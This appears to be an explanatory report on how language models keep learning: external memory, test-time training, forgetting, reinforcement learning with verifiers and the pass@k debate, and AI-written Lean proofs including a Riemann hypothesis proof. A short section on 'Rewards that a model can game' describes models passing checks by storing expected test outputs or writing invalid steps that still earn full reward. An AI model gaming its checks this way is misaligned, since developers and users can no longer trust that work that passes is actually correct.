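An external memory keeps information between conversations and retrieves only what the model needs. It can be a database, or just a file of notes that the model writes for itself.

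The memory's contents are easy to replace. Lewis and colleagues asked their system who held 82 world leadership posts that had changed hands between 2016 and 2018. With a 2016 copy of Wikipedia as its memory, it named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly but only 4% of the 2018 leaders. With a 2018 copy, it named 68% of the 2018 leaders. The researchers hadn't retrained the network, so nearly all the difference came from the memory.

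A memory can also hold methods. In *Dynamic Cheatsheet* (2025), Suzgun and colleagues let models keep notes on what had worked as they went through a series of problems. One task was the Game of 24, in which a player uses arithmetic to make 24 from four numbers. GPT-4o solved about 10% of these puzzles without notes. With notes it solved 99%, because it found that a short Python program could search the combinations, wrote this down, and reused the program.

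This is learning in the sense that earlier work improved later work. But the Game of 24 is an unusually favourable case, because one note is enough to solve every puzzle. A worker's skill often consists of many small judgements that are hard to write down, and a system with external notes can improve only at what it records and finds again.

### Changing the parameters during use

Test-time training changes some of a model's parameters while the model is in use. Tandon and colleagues applied it to long documents in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025). Their transformer uses attention only for nearby tokens. As it reads, it also continues pretraining part of the network on the document, which stores information from earlier pages in the parameters. During the initial training, the researchers chose starting parameters from which such adjustments work well.

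The researchers tested a network with 3 billion parameters, trained on 164 billion tokens. As documents grew longer, its loss improved in the same way as that of a transformer with full attention, and at 128,000 tokens it ran 2.7 times as fast. But it was far worse at finding a particular string hidden in a long text. The adjustments to its parameters preserve what helps to predict the rest of the document, and an arbitrary string usually doesn't. That makes the method a poor replacement for retrieval when the task depends on one exact fact. The network also returns to its starting parameters for each new document, so it keeps nothing it learned from earlier ones.

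In *Nested Learning* (2025), Behrouz and colleagues at Google try to make learning last longer. In a normal transformer, the contents of attention change with every token, while the parameters stay fixed after training. The researchers add parts that change at intermediate speeds, some after a short stretch of text and others much more slowly. The fast parts can pick up new material while the slow ones preserve what the network already knows.

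A 1.3-billion-parameter version of their design, Hope, trained on 100 billion tokens, averaged 57.2% on a set of language tests. A standard transformer of the same size averaged 52.3%. Titans, an earlier Google design with a memory that updates as it reads, averaged 56.8%, so most of the gain over the transformer did not require Hope's additional update speeds. These tests measure general language ability, so they are weak evidence that a model could keep learning for months.

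### Losing old skills

The simplest way to teach a model something permanently is to train it further. But the same parameters serve many purposes, so an adjustment that helps with a new task can worsen performance on an old one, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. According to *Skill Neologisms* (2026), further training can also introduce safety risks.

In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Lin and colleagues measured how much a model forgot when they taught it new facts. They tested it on a separate set of questions that it could answer before. When training could change all the parameters, its score on these questions fell by 89%. With LoRA, a popular method that trains a small set of added parameters, the score fell by 71%.

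Their own method reduced it to 11%, with the same amount of new knowledge. The network contains a large table of memory slots, and each token uses only a few of them. During the additional training, the program changes only slots that the new facts use heavily and ordinary text seldom uses. The table resembles an external memory, except that training sets its contents and nobody can read them. The experiment taught isolated facts, which are easier to keep apart than skills that share many steps.

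Developers can also mix old examples into the new training, which works if they still have those examples and enough compute to train on them again. Or they can leave the network unchanged and train a few artificial tokens that go in front of the prompt. This can't overwrite anything the network has learned, but *Skill Neologisms* points out that such a prefix usually works for just one task, and that developers can't combine several prefixes without more training.

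## Learning by trial and error on checkable tasks

Pretraining teaches a network to predict existing text. In reinforcement learning with a verifier, the network learns from its own attempts at a problem, which a program marks as right or wrong. Developers need a way to recognise a correct answer, but nobody has to write a solution for the model to copy. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that the model can therefore find, by chance, a strategy that appears in no example, such as an extra checking step, and that training will reinforce this strategy if it scores better.

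This stage can be expensive. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports spending $2.6 million on it for the larger of two models. Generating the attempts accounted for 43.8% of the cost, updating the parameters for 43.5% and grading for 12.7%.

### Four attempts at one problem

The usual method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares several attempts at the same problem. Each attempt gets a number called its advantage:

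A = (r − m)/s

Here r is the attempt's reward (1 if it passed, 0 if it failed), and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group.

Suppose a model makes four attempts at 17 × 24 and answers 408, 398, 418 and 308. Only 408 is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.25 and their standard deviation 0.433. The correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.433, or −0.58. The training program then moves the parameters in the direction

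A₁∇ln p₁ + A₂∇ln p₂ + A₃∇ln p₃ + A₄∇ln p₄

where p₁ is the probability that the model gave to the whole first attempt, and ∇ln p₁ is the direction in which changing the parameters raises ln p₁ fastest. Researchers call this a policy gradient. For the correct attempt, it is the step that pretraining would take if the attempt were a piece of training text, multiplied by 1.73. For the wrong attempts, the step runs in reverse. If three of the four attempts had been right, each would have had an advantage of 0.58 and the one failure −1.73, so the rarer outcome always has the larger effect.

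Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so training also reinforces the mistakes in an attempt that reaches the right answer by luck. However, mistakes that occur more often in failed attempts become less likely over many groups.

### The era of experience

David Silver and Richard Sutton make a broader case for this kind of learning in "Welcome to the Era of Experience" (2025). They expect AI to move beyond learning only from human data, according to *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025) from Amii, Sutton's institute in Alberta. VentureBeat's *The era of experience will unleash self-learning AI agents across the web* reports that they expect AI systems to improve increasingly by gathering their own data from the world.

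The argument for trial and error is that human text contains no examples of things that no person has worked out. A model trained on that text can combine what different people know, but it can't learn whether a new idea works just by predicting what they wrote. A system that acts and observes the result can find out, and as it improves, it generates data that no person could have supplied.

The precedent is AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind introduced in 2017 (Silver et al.). Given only the rules of Go, chess and shogi, it began with random moves and learned by playing against itself. It searched ahead before each move, and training adjusted its neural network to favour the moves the search preferred and to predict the winner more accurately. Within a day, AlphaZero was beating the strongest existing program in each game, without having seen a human game. A closely related program, AlphaGo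 Zero, won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had learned partly from human games and beaten the champion Lee Sedol.

The comparison with Go is limited because a language model can't start learning from random output. A program that plays Go against itself always produces a winner, so even random play gives it something to learn from. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 possible texts of 100 tokens, and a network that wrote at random would never produce a valid proof for the verifier to accept. Language models need pretraining on human text so that they succeed often enough for reinforcement to work. Researchers disagree about whether the later training adds abilities the base model lacked.

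### Counting what a model can solve

Most of the dispute turns on a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model finds an answer once in 100 tries on average, it has about a 92% chance (1 − 0.99^256) of finding it at least once in 256 tries.

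Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@256 at the same time. Suppose that a test has two problems, and that training makes a model much better at one but costs it a rare solution to the other:

| | Success rate on problem 1 | Success rate on problem 2 | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 1% | 15.5% | 96% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The trained models did better with one attempt, but their base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts than its trained version did. In another experiment, the share of training problems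 solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell. The base models could also solve nearly all the problems that their trained versions could.

One objection is that a model with enough attempts will guess right. Answers in the AIME, a mathematics competition that Yue and colleagues used, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. To check for lucky guesses, they read the base model's solutions to the 25 hardest problems it had solved on an easier test, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. They found the same pattern in programming, where a guess has almost no chance of passing a test suite.

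Higher pass@1 is still useful, because most people who ask a question want one answer and can't check 256. But if the training only raises pass@1, it makes the model more reliable without achieving what Silver and Sutton hope for, which is to take the model past the limits of its pretraining.

### Evidence that training only sharpens

"Sharpening" means making a model's likely answers more likely and its unlikely ones less likely, which can be done without any training. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) draws answers from a base model as if each answer's probability had been raised to a power and rescaled. For example, if two answers have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, raising both to the fourth power and rescaling gives 0.84 and 0.16. On tests of mathematics, programming and science, the method matched the single-attempt scores of reinforcement learning.

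Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, examined the internal signals of models with 1.5 billion parameters. Training mostly strengthened signals for formatting, such as breaks between steps and the markers around a final answer. Adding these signals to the base model by hand recovered about 80% of the improvement, much of which came from putting answers where the grader could find them. But much longer training raised the share of problems with a correct answer in any format from 30.0% to 40.8%.

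They also took 29 school problems that one base model got wrong when it always chose the most likely token but got right after training. The base model solved each of them within 64 randomly sampled attempts. But it was right on 23.5% of single attempts, so these problems were well within its ability, and the result is little evidence about harder ones.

*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compares 20 published models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Yang divided each change in score into three parts: finishing before the token limit, being right more often after finishing, and solving problems on which the base model had finished eight attempts, all wrong. With limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing accounted for 82% of the combined change from the first two parts. When the base models had enough tokens to finish, most of the gain came from being right more often. Newly solved problems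 never added more than 2.1 percentage points.

Some of those new solutions were luck. Yang drew more attempts and read the solutions for 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, and could confirm 3.5% of them. On another 28 problems, which the base model sometimes solved, every step that made the trained model's answer right also appeared in the base model's other attempts. All 20 models started from ones that already wrote long chains of thought, often learned from a stronger model, which may have left less to discover. Yue and colleagues found that copying a stronger model's reasoning, unlike reinforcement learning, increases the range of problems a model can solve.

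### Evidence of new ability

The softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so a base model might write any possible text, including proofs that nobody has found. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports an argument that trial-and-error training cannot create new ability even in principle, because it can only choose among tokens that the base model might have written anyway. The argument proves too little because it ignores whether the base model would find a solution in a realistic number of attempts. If training raises the chance of solving a problem from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 per attempt, the chance of solving it at least once in 1,024 attempts (pass@1,024) rises from 10% to almost 100%. That makes a practical difference whether one calls it sharpening or a new ability.

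The 2025 ProRL paper claims such gains from unusually long training. It argues that the trained model can solve some problems that the base model cannot, even with extensive sampling, according to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026). Yang included a later version, ProRL v2, in the comparison and attributed its whole gain in physics to finishing within the token limit. But that conclusion depends partly on leaving out problems on which the base model sometimes ran out of tokens. If the problems in that group that the base model never got right were counted as unsolved, ProRL v2's gain from newly solved problems would rise to 6.7 points.

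Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on the task. After training on mathematics, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model usually did worse than its base model on mathematics problems when both had 1,024 attempts at each problem. On a planning puzzle called BoxNet, which the base model rarely solved, the success rate rose from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024 attempts.

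The trained model used fewer solution methods per question than the base model, but 12.7% of its answers used a method that didn't appear in any of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. On one programming problem, all 16 base answers compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's answers used a faster binary search. Sixteen answers are too few to show that the base model never uses a method, since one that it uses once in 100 tries would be absent from 16 answers 85% of the time.

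Abdulsalam and colleagues avoided much of this uncertainty by training a small transformer from scratch on an invented set of rules for rewriting strings of letters. One rule might replace "ae" with "c" and another "bc" with "a". In pretraining, the model saw only single steps of this kind. It then had to reduce a long string to one letter within 256 tokens, which was too few to solve the harder problems one step at a time.

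The base model solved no problems at the two hardest levels in 1,024 attempts per problem. After reinforcement learning, the model solved problems at these levels within 16 attempts. It had learned to merge steps, for example turning "bae" directly into "a", and later in training it used such shortcuts more often than single steps. When trained with a simpler method, imitating its own successful attempts, the model improved faster at first but then stalled. This method gave it no failed attempts for comparison, so it also copied invalid steps that happened to appear in successful ones.

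The researchers repeated the test with Qwen3-4B, an ordinary pretrained language model, on simplifying logic circuits. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 circuits at four levels of increasing difficulty within 16 attempts, whereas before it rarely solved any within 1,024. The trained model also correctly applied, on 7 of 9 circuits, a simplification that no example had shown and no training problem had required.

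This is the best evidence here that reinforcement learning can build a procedure that the base model practically never produces. But the problems were hard because of the token limit, so a base model with more tokens might have solved some of them one step at a time. Some of the gain therefore comes from finishing, in Yang's sense, though the model did more than cut out hesitation, because it found valid shorter routes.

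Pretraining mattered too. When the base model had seen the shortening rules mostly one at a time, instead of several in a row, it never reliably learned the shortcuts. Zhang, Neubig and Yue found a similar effect in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025). They pretrained small networks on word problems with two to ten arithmetic operations. On problems of this length, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but not pass@128. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 on problems longer than any in pretraining, by up to 42 percentage points. The networks could transfer the skill to another setting, such as from a zoo to a school, if about 1% of their pretraining data used that setting, but not if only 0.1% did.

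The findings may seem to conflict mainly because the two sides test different problems. Standard mathematics and programming tests resemble much of what is on the web, so the base model already has most of the solutions, and training mainly makes it produce them more reliably. Models learn new procedures when a problem is slightly too hard for the base model but it already has the parts of a solution. The clearest evidence of this comes from small models and artificial tasks, so it is uncertain how often it happens in the much longer training of leading models.

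### A small model that beat much larger ones

This method suits tasks where a computer can measure success exactly. In *How to Train Your Little Dragon*, Tang, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to speed up GPU kernels, small programs that each carry out an operation such as multiplying two matrices on a graphics chip. A kernel's speed depends on how it divides up the work and where it keeps intermediate results, and these choices affect each other.

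The researchers first ran a search program that tries many combinations and times them. They trained the model to imitate the best results, using over 100,000 examples. Then they used reinforcement learning. The model wrote a script of instructions for the compiler, the software that builds the kernel, and its reward depended on how far the script got:

| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| The script is unreadable | 0 |
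| The compiler can't apply it | 0.05 to 0.10 |
| It applies but doesn't compile | 0.15 |
| It compiles but gives a wrong result | 0.35 |
| The result is correct | 1, plus a bonus for speed |

On 116 new tasks, the trained model beat all the larger models that the researchers tested, including these two:

| Model | Correct | Correct and over 10 times the default speed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 9.4% | 6.0% |
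| Claude Opus 5 | 64.0% | 37.0% |
| 8B model after imitating search results | 89.3% | 65.0% |
| 8B model after reinforcement learning as well | 91.3% | 77.7% |

Imitation alone was enough to beat the frontier models, and reinforcement learning mainly made the kernels faster. The comparison of correctness is also uneven, because the larger models had no special training for this task and had to write whole kernels in another format. When the task was to improve an existing script, every model used the researchers' own format, which only the small model had practised. On that task, the small model was correct 92.0% of the time, compared with 45.8% for Opus 5.

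The study supports part of Silver and Sutton's case, because its model learned from kernel instructions that came from running and timing programs, not from human experts. The model could beat the search program that had supplied its examples. On one matrix multiplication, the model's first script made the kernel 585 times as fast as the default, compared with 374 times for the search. It took about a minute, while the search took 50. But the model had already been pretrained on human code, and its skill covers a single narrow job.

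### Tasks without a verifier

A program can test a kernel in seconds, but no program can reliably decide whether a legal strategy is wise or an essay is good. Developers can have another model judge such tasks, but the judge's mistakes then become part of the reward. They can also hope that training on tasks a program can check improves a model's skill on the others. Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tests one model's score rose while the other's fell, so developers can't count on the skill spreading.

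The software engineer Sean Goedecke suspects that this leaves odd gaps in what models can do. In *LLMs are terrible at designing AI systems* (2026), he describes a user who asked a coding agent for a tool that flags contradictions between notes. The agent spent weeks on a system that turned the notes into logical formulas for a solver, when it could have asked a language model to compare them. One of his explanations is that training environments rarely let a model call another model, so models are rarely rewarded for doing so. He says he doesn't know this for a fact, and he prefers the explanation that agents are poor at software design.

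### Rewards that a model can game

Training reinforces whatever passes the check, even if it isn't what the developer wanted. For example, a program can pass a test suite by storing the expected outputs. In the letter-rewriting task, the reward depended only on the format and the final letter, so an answer with invalid steps could receive the full reward. Tang and colleagues checked each kernel's output on one randomly generated test case, so a kernel could pass and still fail on other inputs.

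Zhang and colleagues found that checking the steps as well as the answer reduced gaming and improved accuracy on their arithmetic problems, for which a program provided the correct steps. A proof assistant can also check every step of a formal proof, but in most fields the reasoning is harder to check than the answer.

### Rewards too rare to learn from

If every attempt in a group fails, every reward equals the average, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from that group. With a success rate of 1% and eight attempts per group, 92% of groups contain no success. Training on other problems can also make the rare solution even rarer. Yang cites work that attributes some of the loss in pass@k at large k to this effect.

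Being able to carry out every step of a solution may not be enough for a model to learn by trial and error either. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) found that small models could carry out each step reliably and still fail to improve, because they never produced a complete solution during training. After the models trained on a modest number of worked examples that combined the steps, reinforcement learning produced large gains. The kernel model had a similar problem. Before any special training, it wrote no correct kernels in 928 attempts at the new tasks, so it had to imitate the search results before it could learn from its own attempts.

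Rewarding partial progress can take the place of worked examples. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), a base model produced a target behaviour about 0.5% of the time. Training failed when only the complete behaviour earned a reward, but the rate rose to nearly 50% when partial progress was rewarded too. Another remedy is to keep choosing problems at the edge of what the model can currently do. *Frontier Learning* (2026) reports that this approach scored 71.8 on one task, compared with 33.3 for the alternatives.

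In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) added a few solutions from a stronger model before each round of training, for problems that the model never solved. Across five models, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Some of that gain probably came from the stronger model's solutions, so it isn't clear how much the models could have improved through trial and error alone.

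## Language models combined with proof checkers

Proof assistants check each step of a formal proof against the basic rules of logic. Until recently, people had to write these proofs by hand. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack balls, took about 20 work-years. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had written in 11 days.

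### What Lean accepts and rejects

Mathematicians mostly use a proof assistant called Lean. A very small theorem takes two lines:

```
theorem two_eq_two : 2 = 2 := by
  rfl
```

The first line names the theorem and states it. The second is the proof, where the command "rfl", short for reflexivity, makes Lean work out both sides and confirm that they are the same. If someone changes the statement to 2 = 3, Lean reports an error, and no valid proof can fix it. However, Abramov (2025) explains in *The Math Is Haunted* that the word "sorry" stands in for a proof the author plans to write later, and Lean accepts it for any statement, including 2 = 3. Its use is easy to detect because Lean gives a warning and can list every unproved assumption behind a theorem.

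Longer proofs build on earlier ones. Lean's main library, Mathlib, contains nearly 300,000 theorems that any new proof can cite. Lean turns whatever commands a proof uses into elementary steps, which a fairly small program called the kernel checks. The check is the same whether a person or a machine wrote the proof.

A proof assistant works well with an unreliable language model because a sound kernel rejects invalid proofs, so the model's mistakes waste time but don't get into the result. If a model writes a valid proof of some theorem once in 1,000 attempts, it has a 99% chance of writing at least one in 5,000 attempts, and the kernel will identify it. If a second language model did the checking instead and wrongly approved 1% of the invalid proofs, it would approve about ten invalid proofs for every valid one.

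Kernels can have bugs too. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, mentions a recent one in Lean's kernel that affected its soundness, the guarantee that it never accepts a false proof. The usual precaution is to check a proof with several independently written kernels, since they are unlikely to share a bug.

### AlphaGeometry

*Solving Olympiad Geometry without Human Demonstrations* (Trinh et al., 2024) describes AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system that combines a small language model with a deduction engine, a program that applies a fixed list of geometric rules and some algebra. The engine draws every consequence it can from the facts in a problem. If these don't include the goal, the language model proposes a construction, such as a new point or line, and the engine starts again with the larger figure.

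In the simplest example, triangle ABC has equal sides AB and AC, and the task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. The model proposes adding D, the midpoint of BC. Triangles ABD and ACD then have three pairs of equal sides, so they are congruent, and the angles at B and C are equal.

The model learned to propose constructions without training on any human proofs. A program drew random figures, the engine derived what it could from each, and the program traced each conclusion back to the points it depended on. Whenever a proof used a point that didn't appear in the conclusion, that point became an example of a useful construction. This produced about 100 million proofs, 9 million of which used such points.

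The researchers tested different combinations on 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students:

| System | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 writing whole proofs | 0 |
| Deduction engine alone | 14 |
| Engine with constructions from GPT-4 | 15 |
| Engine with constructions from hand-written rules | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |
| Average gold medallist | 25.9 |

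The engine alone produced more than half of the solutions. Adding a general language model contributed almost nothing, while adding the specially trained model contributed eleven more. But a later program called HAGeo, described in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025), solved 28 of the 30 problems with better hand-written rules and no neural network. Solving geometry problems of this kind evidently requires a good source of constructions, which doesn't have to be a language model.

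### AlphaProof

In most of mathematics, statements have too many consequences for an engine to derive them all. AlphaProof, another DeepMind system, uses Lean instead. Its network takes the current goal as input and proposes a line of proof. Lean either rejects the line or applies it and returns what remains to be proved. A search procedure explores the most promising lines first, and reinforcement learning makes the network more likely to propose lines that led to complete proofs.

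AlphaProof's network needed far more practice problems than anyone had written in Lean, so DeepMind had a language model translate about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million formal ones. Many translations were wrong, but this did little harm because a mistranslated problem was still a precise statement that AlphaProof could practise proving or disproving. For a very hard problem, the system also generated many variants and trained on them before returning to the original.

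At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof and a newer version of AlphaGeometry together solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. AlphaProof solved three of the four, including the hardest problem, which only five contestants solved. It solved neither of the two combinatorics problems. Experts had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and the computation took up to three days, while contestants get nine hours.

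Some of the problems required finding an answer, such as all the numbers with a certain property, as well as proving it. A general language model generated hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones. Nobody can measure how well AlphaProof would work without Lean, because Lean provides its training reward and determines whether a search has succeeded.

A year later, in 2025, experimental models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI wrote their Olympiad solutions in ordinary English within the contest's time limits. People graded the solutions, and each model solved five of the six problems, enough for gold. The models did this without a proof assistant checking their work as they went, but proof assistants could have helped during training, which the companies have not fully disclosed. Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic that works in Lean, also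 solved five of the Olympiad problems. On the Putnam, a contest for North American undergraduates, the Lean-based AxiomProver solved 8 of 12 problems during the competition, according to the website of the Lean project.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Olympiad problems have short solutions, and their authors know them in advance. Nobody knew a solution to the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann stated in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which for large enough s is

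ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

and which mathematicians extend to nearly all complex numbers s. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Riemann conjectured that every other zero has a real part of exactly 1/2. This determines how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the standard estimate is off by only about 38,000. If the hypothesis holds, the error never grows much faster than the square root of the number one counts up to.

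People claim to have proved the Riemann hypothesis every year, and almost all of them are wrong (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*). On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof also covers the generalized Riemann hypothesis for a large family of related functions.

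Alpöge had hoped to work on the problem since he was a student, and he chose the approach. A version of the hypothesis for another kind of number system was proved in the 1940s, and Sergei Stepanov later found an elementary proof. Stepanov bounded the number of solutions of an equation by constructing a polynomial that is zero at all of them. If the polynomial has degree 100, it has at most 100 zeros, so the equation has at most 100 solutions. If each solution is a tenfold zero, there are at most ten. This repetition, called multiplicity, makes the method powerful. Mathematicians detect it by differentiating the polynomial, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number.

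Alpöge wanted a substitute for multiplicity that would work with ordinary primes. By his account, he guided Claude towards combining two ideas that they had seen work together in a simpler setting, and they obtained the equivalent of a double zero. Late in the work, Claude suggested going much further with a chain of theta lifts. A theta lift turns one highly symmetrical function into another with different symmetries, and each lift in the chain has the same effect as one more repetition of a zero. For a sum over the primes up to X, Claude proposed a chain of about √X lifts, or about 1,000 for the primes up to a million. Alpöge writes that this part of the mathematics was outside his expertise and that Claude was well ahead of him by the end.

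*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) explains the rest of the argument. The chains of lifts give an upper limit on certain weighted sums over primes. A zero with a real part greater than 1/2 would eventually push such a sum above the limit, so there can be no such zero. The zeros come in mirror-image pairs around the line at 1/2, so there can be none to the left of the line either.

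### Checking 17 million lines

Alpöge released only Lean code, about 17 million lines in 175,187 files. He had generated a version in ordinary mathematical prose, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages and he considered it unfit to publish. No referee could check a proof of that length. An author who made one fatal mistake every 10,000 pages on average would have about a 1 in 70 billion chance of writing 250,000 pages without one.

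The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the next day, certifies that the proof is correct. Experts in Lean and number theory had examined the wording of Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis before this proof existed. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's Lean code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that his final theorem was exactly Mathlib's statement, and several kernels in different programming languages accepted the proof. Two of these kernels come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof, so long as ordinary set theory is sound.

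Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, ran his own checks with help from Anthropic's coding agent. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, which also rules out any hidden "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. An independent kernel checked all 1,484,729 definitions and intermediate results that the theorems depend on.

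None of this made the proof readable. *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026) reports that only one of the files contained any comments. The final argument made up 6.6% of the code. The rest built up the mathematics it relied on, much of which no one had put into Lean before. Volunteers who tried to delete unused parts could remove only about 8%, and their version didn't compile.

On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released a rewritten proof, also produced with Claude. It proves the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines and passed the same kinds of checks. It compiles in an hour or two on an ordinary 12-core computer, whereas the original took 21 hours on a powerful cloud machine. A second edition of about 300,000 lines includes explanations for human readers.

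Understanding the proof will take much longer than checking it did. Rubinstein wrote a guide to the argument with the help of three AI systems. The 265-page draft of 22 November reduces the hypothesis to thirteen other statements in classical terms but doesn't fully prove any of them.

A second proof of the generalized hypothesis appeared on the same day as Alpöge's. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, recounts that the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who had written it without AI. An expert had been reading the draft for months. Within about eight hours of the posting, several people had used AI models to find problems in it. Mathematicians could trust Alpöge's code by the next day, although it was far harder to read than Masullo's draft.

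### Local smoothing

OpenAI's proof of the local smoothing conjecture came about differently. The conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991, concerns waves that come to a focus, as light does behind a lens. It implies that extreme focusing can last only a very short time. Guth, Wang and Zhang proved it for two dimensions in 2019. The local smoothing conjecture also implies the Kakeya conjecture, which is about how little space a needle needs to point in every direction. Wang and Zahl proved the Kakeya conjecture for three dimensions in 2025.

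OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture in every dimension, which also settled the Kakeya conjecture. According to 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*, the key was a new auxiliary differential equation. The models produced the written proof on 18 October and a Lean version the next day, and both became public on 26 October. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes such manuscripts as "a form of raw research data", which mathematicians still have to turn into understanding.

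The two proofs also needed different amounts of human help. Torres cites Quanta Magazine's comparison of Alpöge's months of expert guidance with the results OpenAI released earlier in October, most of which came from a single prompt. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that those results comprise 372 solved or partly solved problems out of about 4,000 attempted, with an average of three hours' work on each.

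### Discovery or certification

In AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof, the checker helps find the proof. After each step, it computes what follows or what remains to be proved, and the next step depends on the result. For local smoothing, the complete argument existed a day before the Lean version, so Lean can't have suggested the new equation, though it could have exposed gaps that needed repair.

OpenAI's October results are further evidence that models can discover proofs without a checker's help. Leech and colleagues report that only 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. But having a Lean proof gave people more reason to rely on a result. OpenAI soon withdrew three papers because of a sign error, and Xena notes that none of the three had a Lean version. Another 14 proofs needed repairs, which is normal for new mathematics. Three withdrawals among hundreds of papers is a low number,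 but it only includes mistakes found by then.

The Riemann proof falls between these cases. The ideas Alpöge singles out came from analogies with older mathematics, which suggests that Lean was not their source. However, he was relying on Claude for long stretches of an argument he couldn't judge himself. A proof assistant lets a collaborator build on such work without taking it on trust, which probably matters more as arguments get longer. When a solution is two pages long, a good mathematician can check it, and a model that rereads its own work may catch most of its mistakes.

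Lean's role in the rewriting is clearer. It can check immediately whether a shortened proof still works, so Claude could try drastic changes to a text that nobody fully understood. People can also simplify proofs the traditional way. In October, OpenAI's models proved that certain exceptional zeros, called Landau–Siegel zeros, don't exist. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes how mathematicians then competed to find simpler proofs, often in conversation with AI models, until an undergraduate had a three-page version.

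Mathematicians have also started to check their own papers this way. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions for anyone with a subscription to a leading AI model.

### What the check leaves open

A Lean proof guarantees that the formal statement is true, but someone still has to check that the statement means what people think it means. Buzzard's example is Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3 and a, b and c are positive whole numbers. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so a version for all natural numbers is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts this version as a valid statement and rejects only attempts to prove it.

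The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis had a similar pitfall. The zeta function has no value at s = 1, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere, and Mathlib's definition happens to give about −0.977 there. If that value had been 0, s = 1 would have counted as a zero with the wrong real part, making the formal statement false whether or not the actual hypothesis is true. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* explains that the first formal version, by the mathematicians David Loeffler and Michael Stoll, didn't exclude s = 1, and that the current version does because two colleagues noticed the danger.

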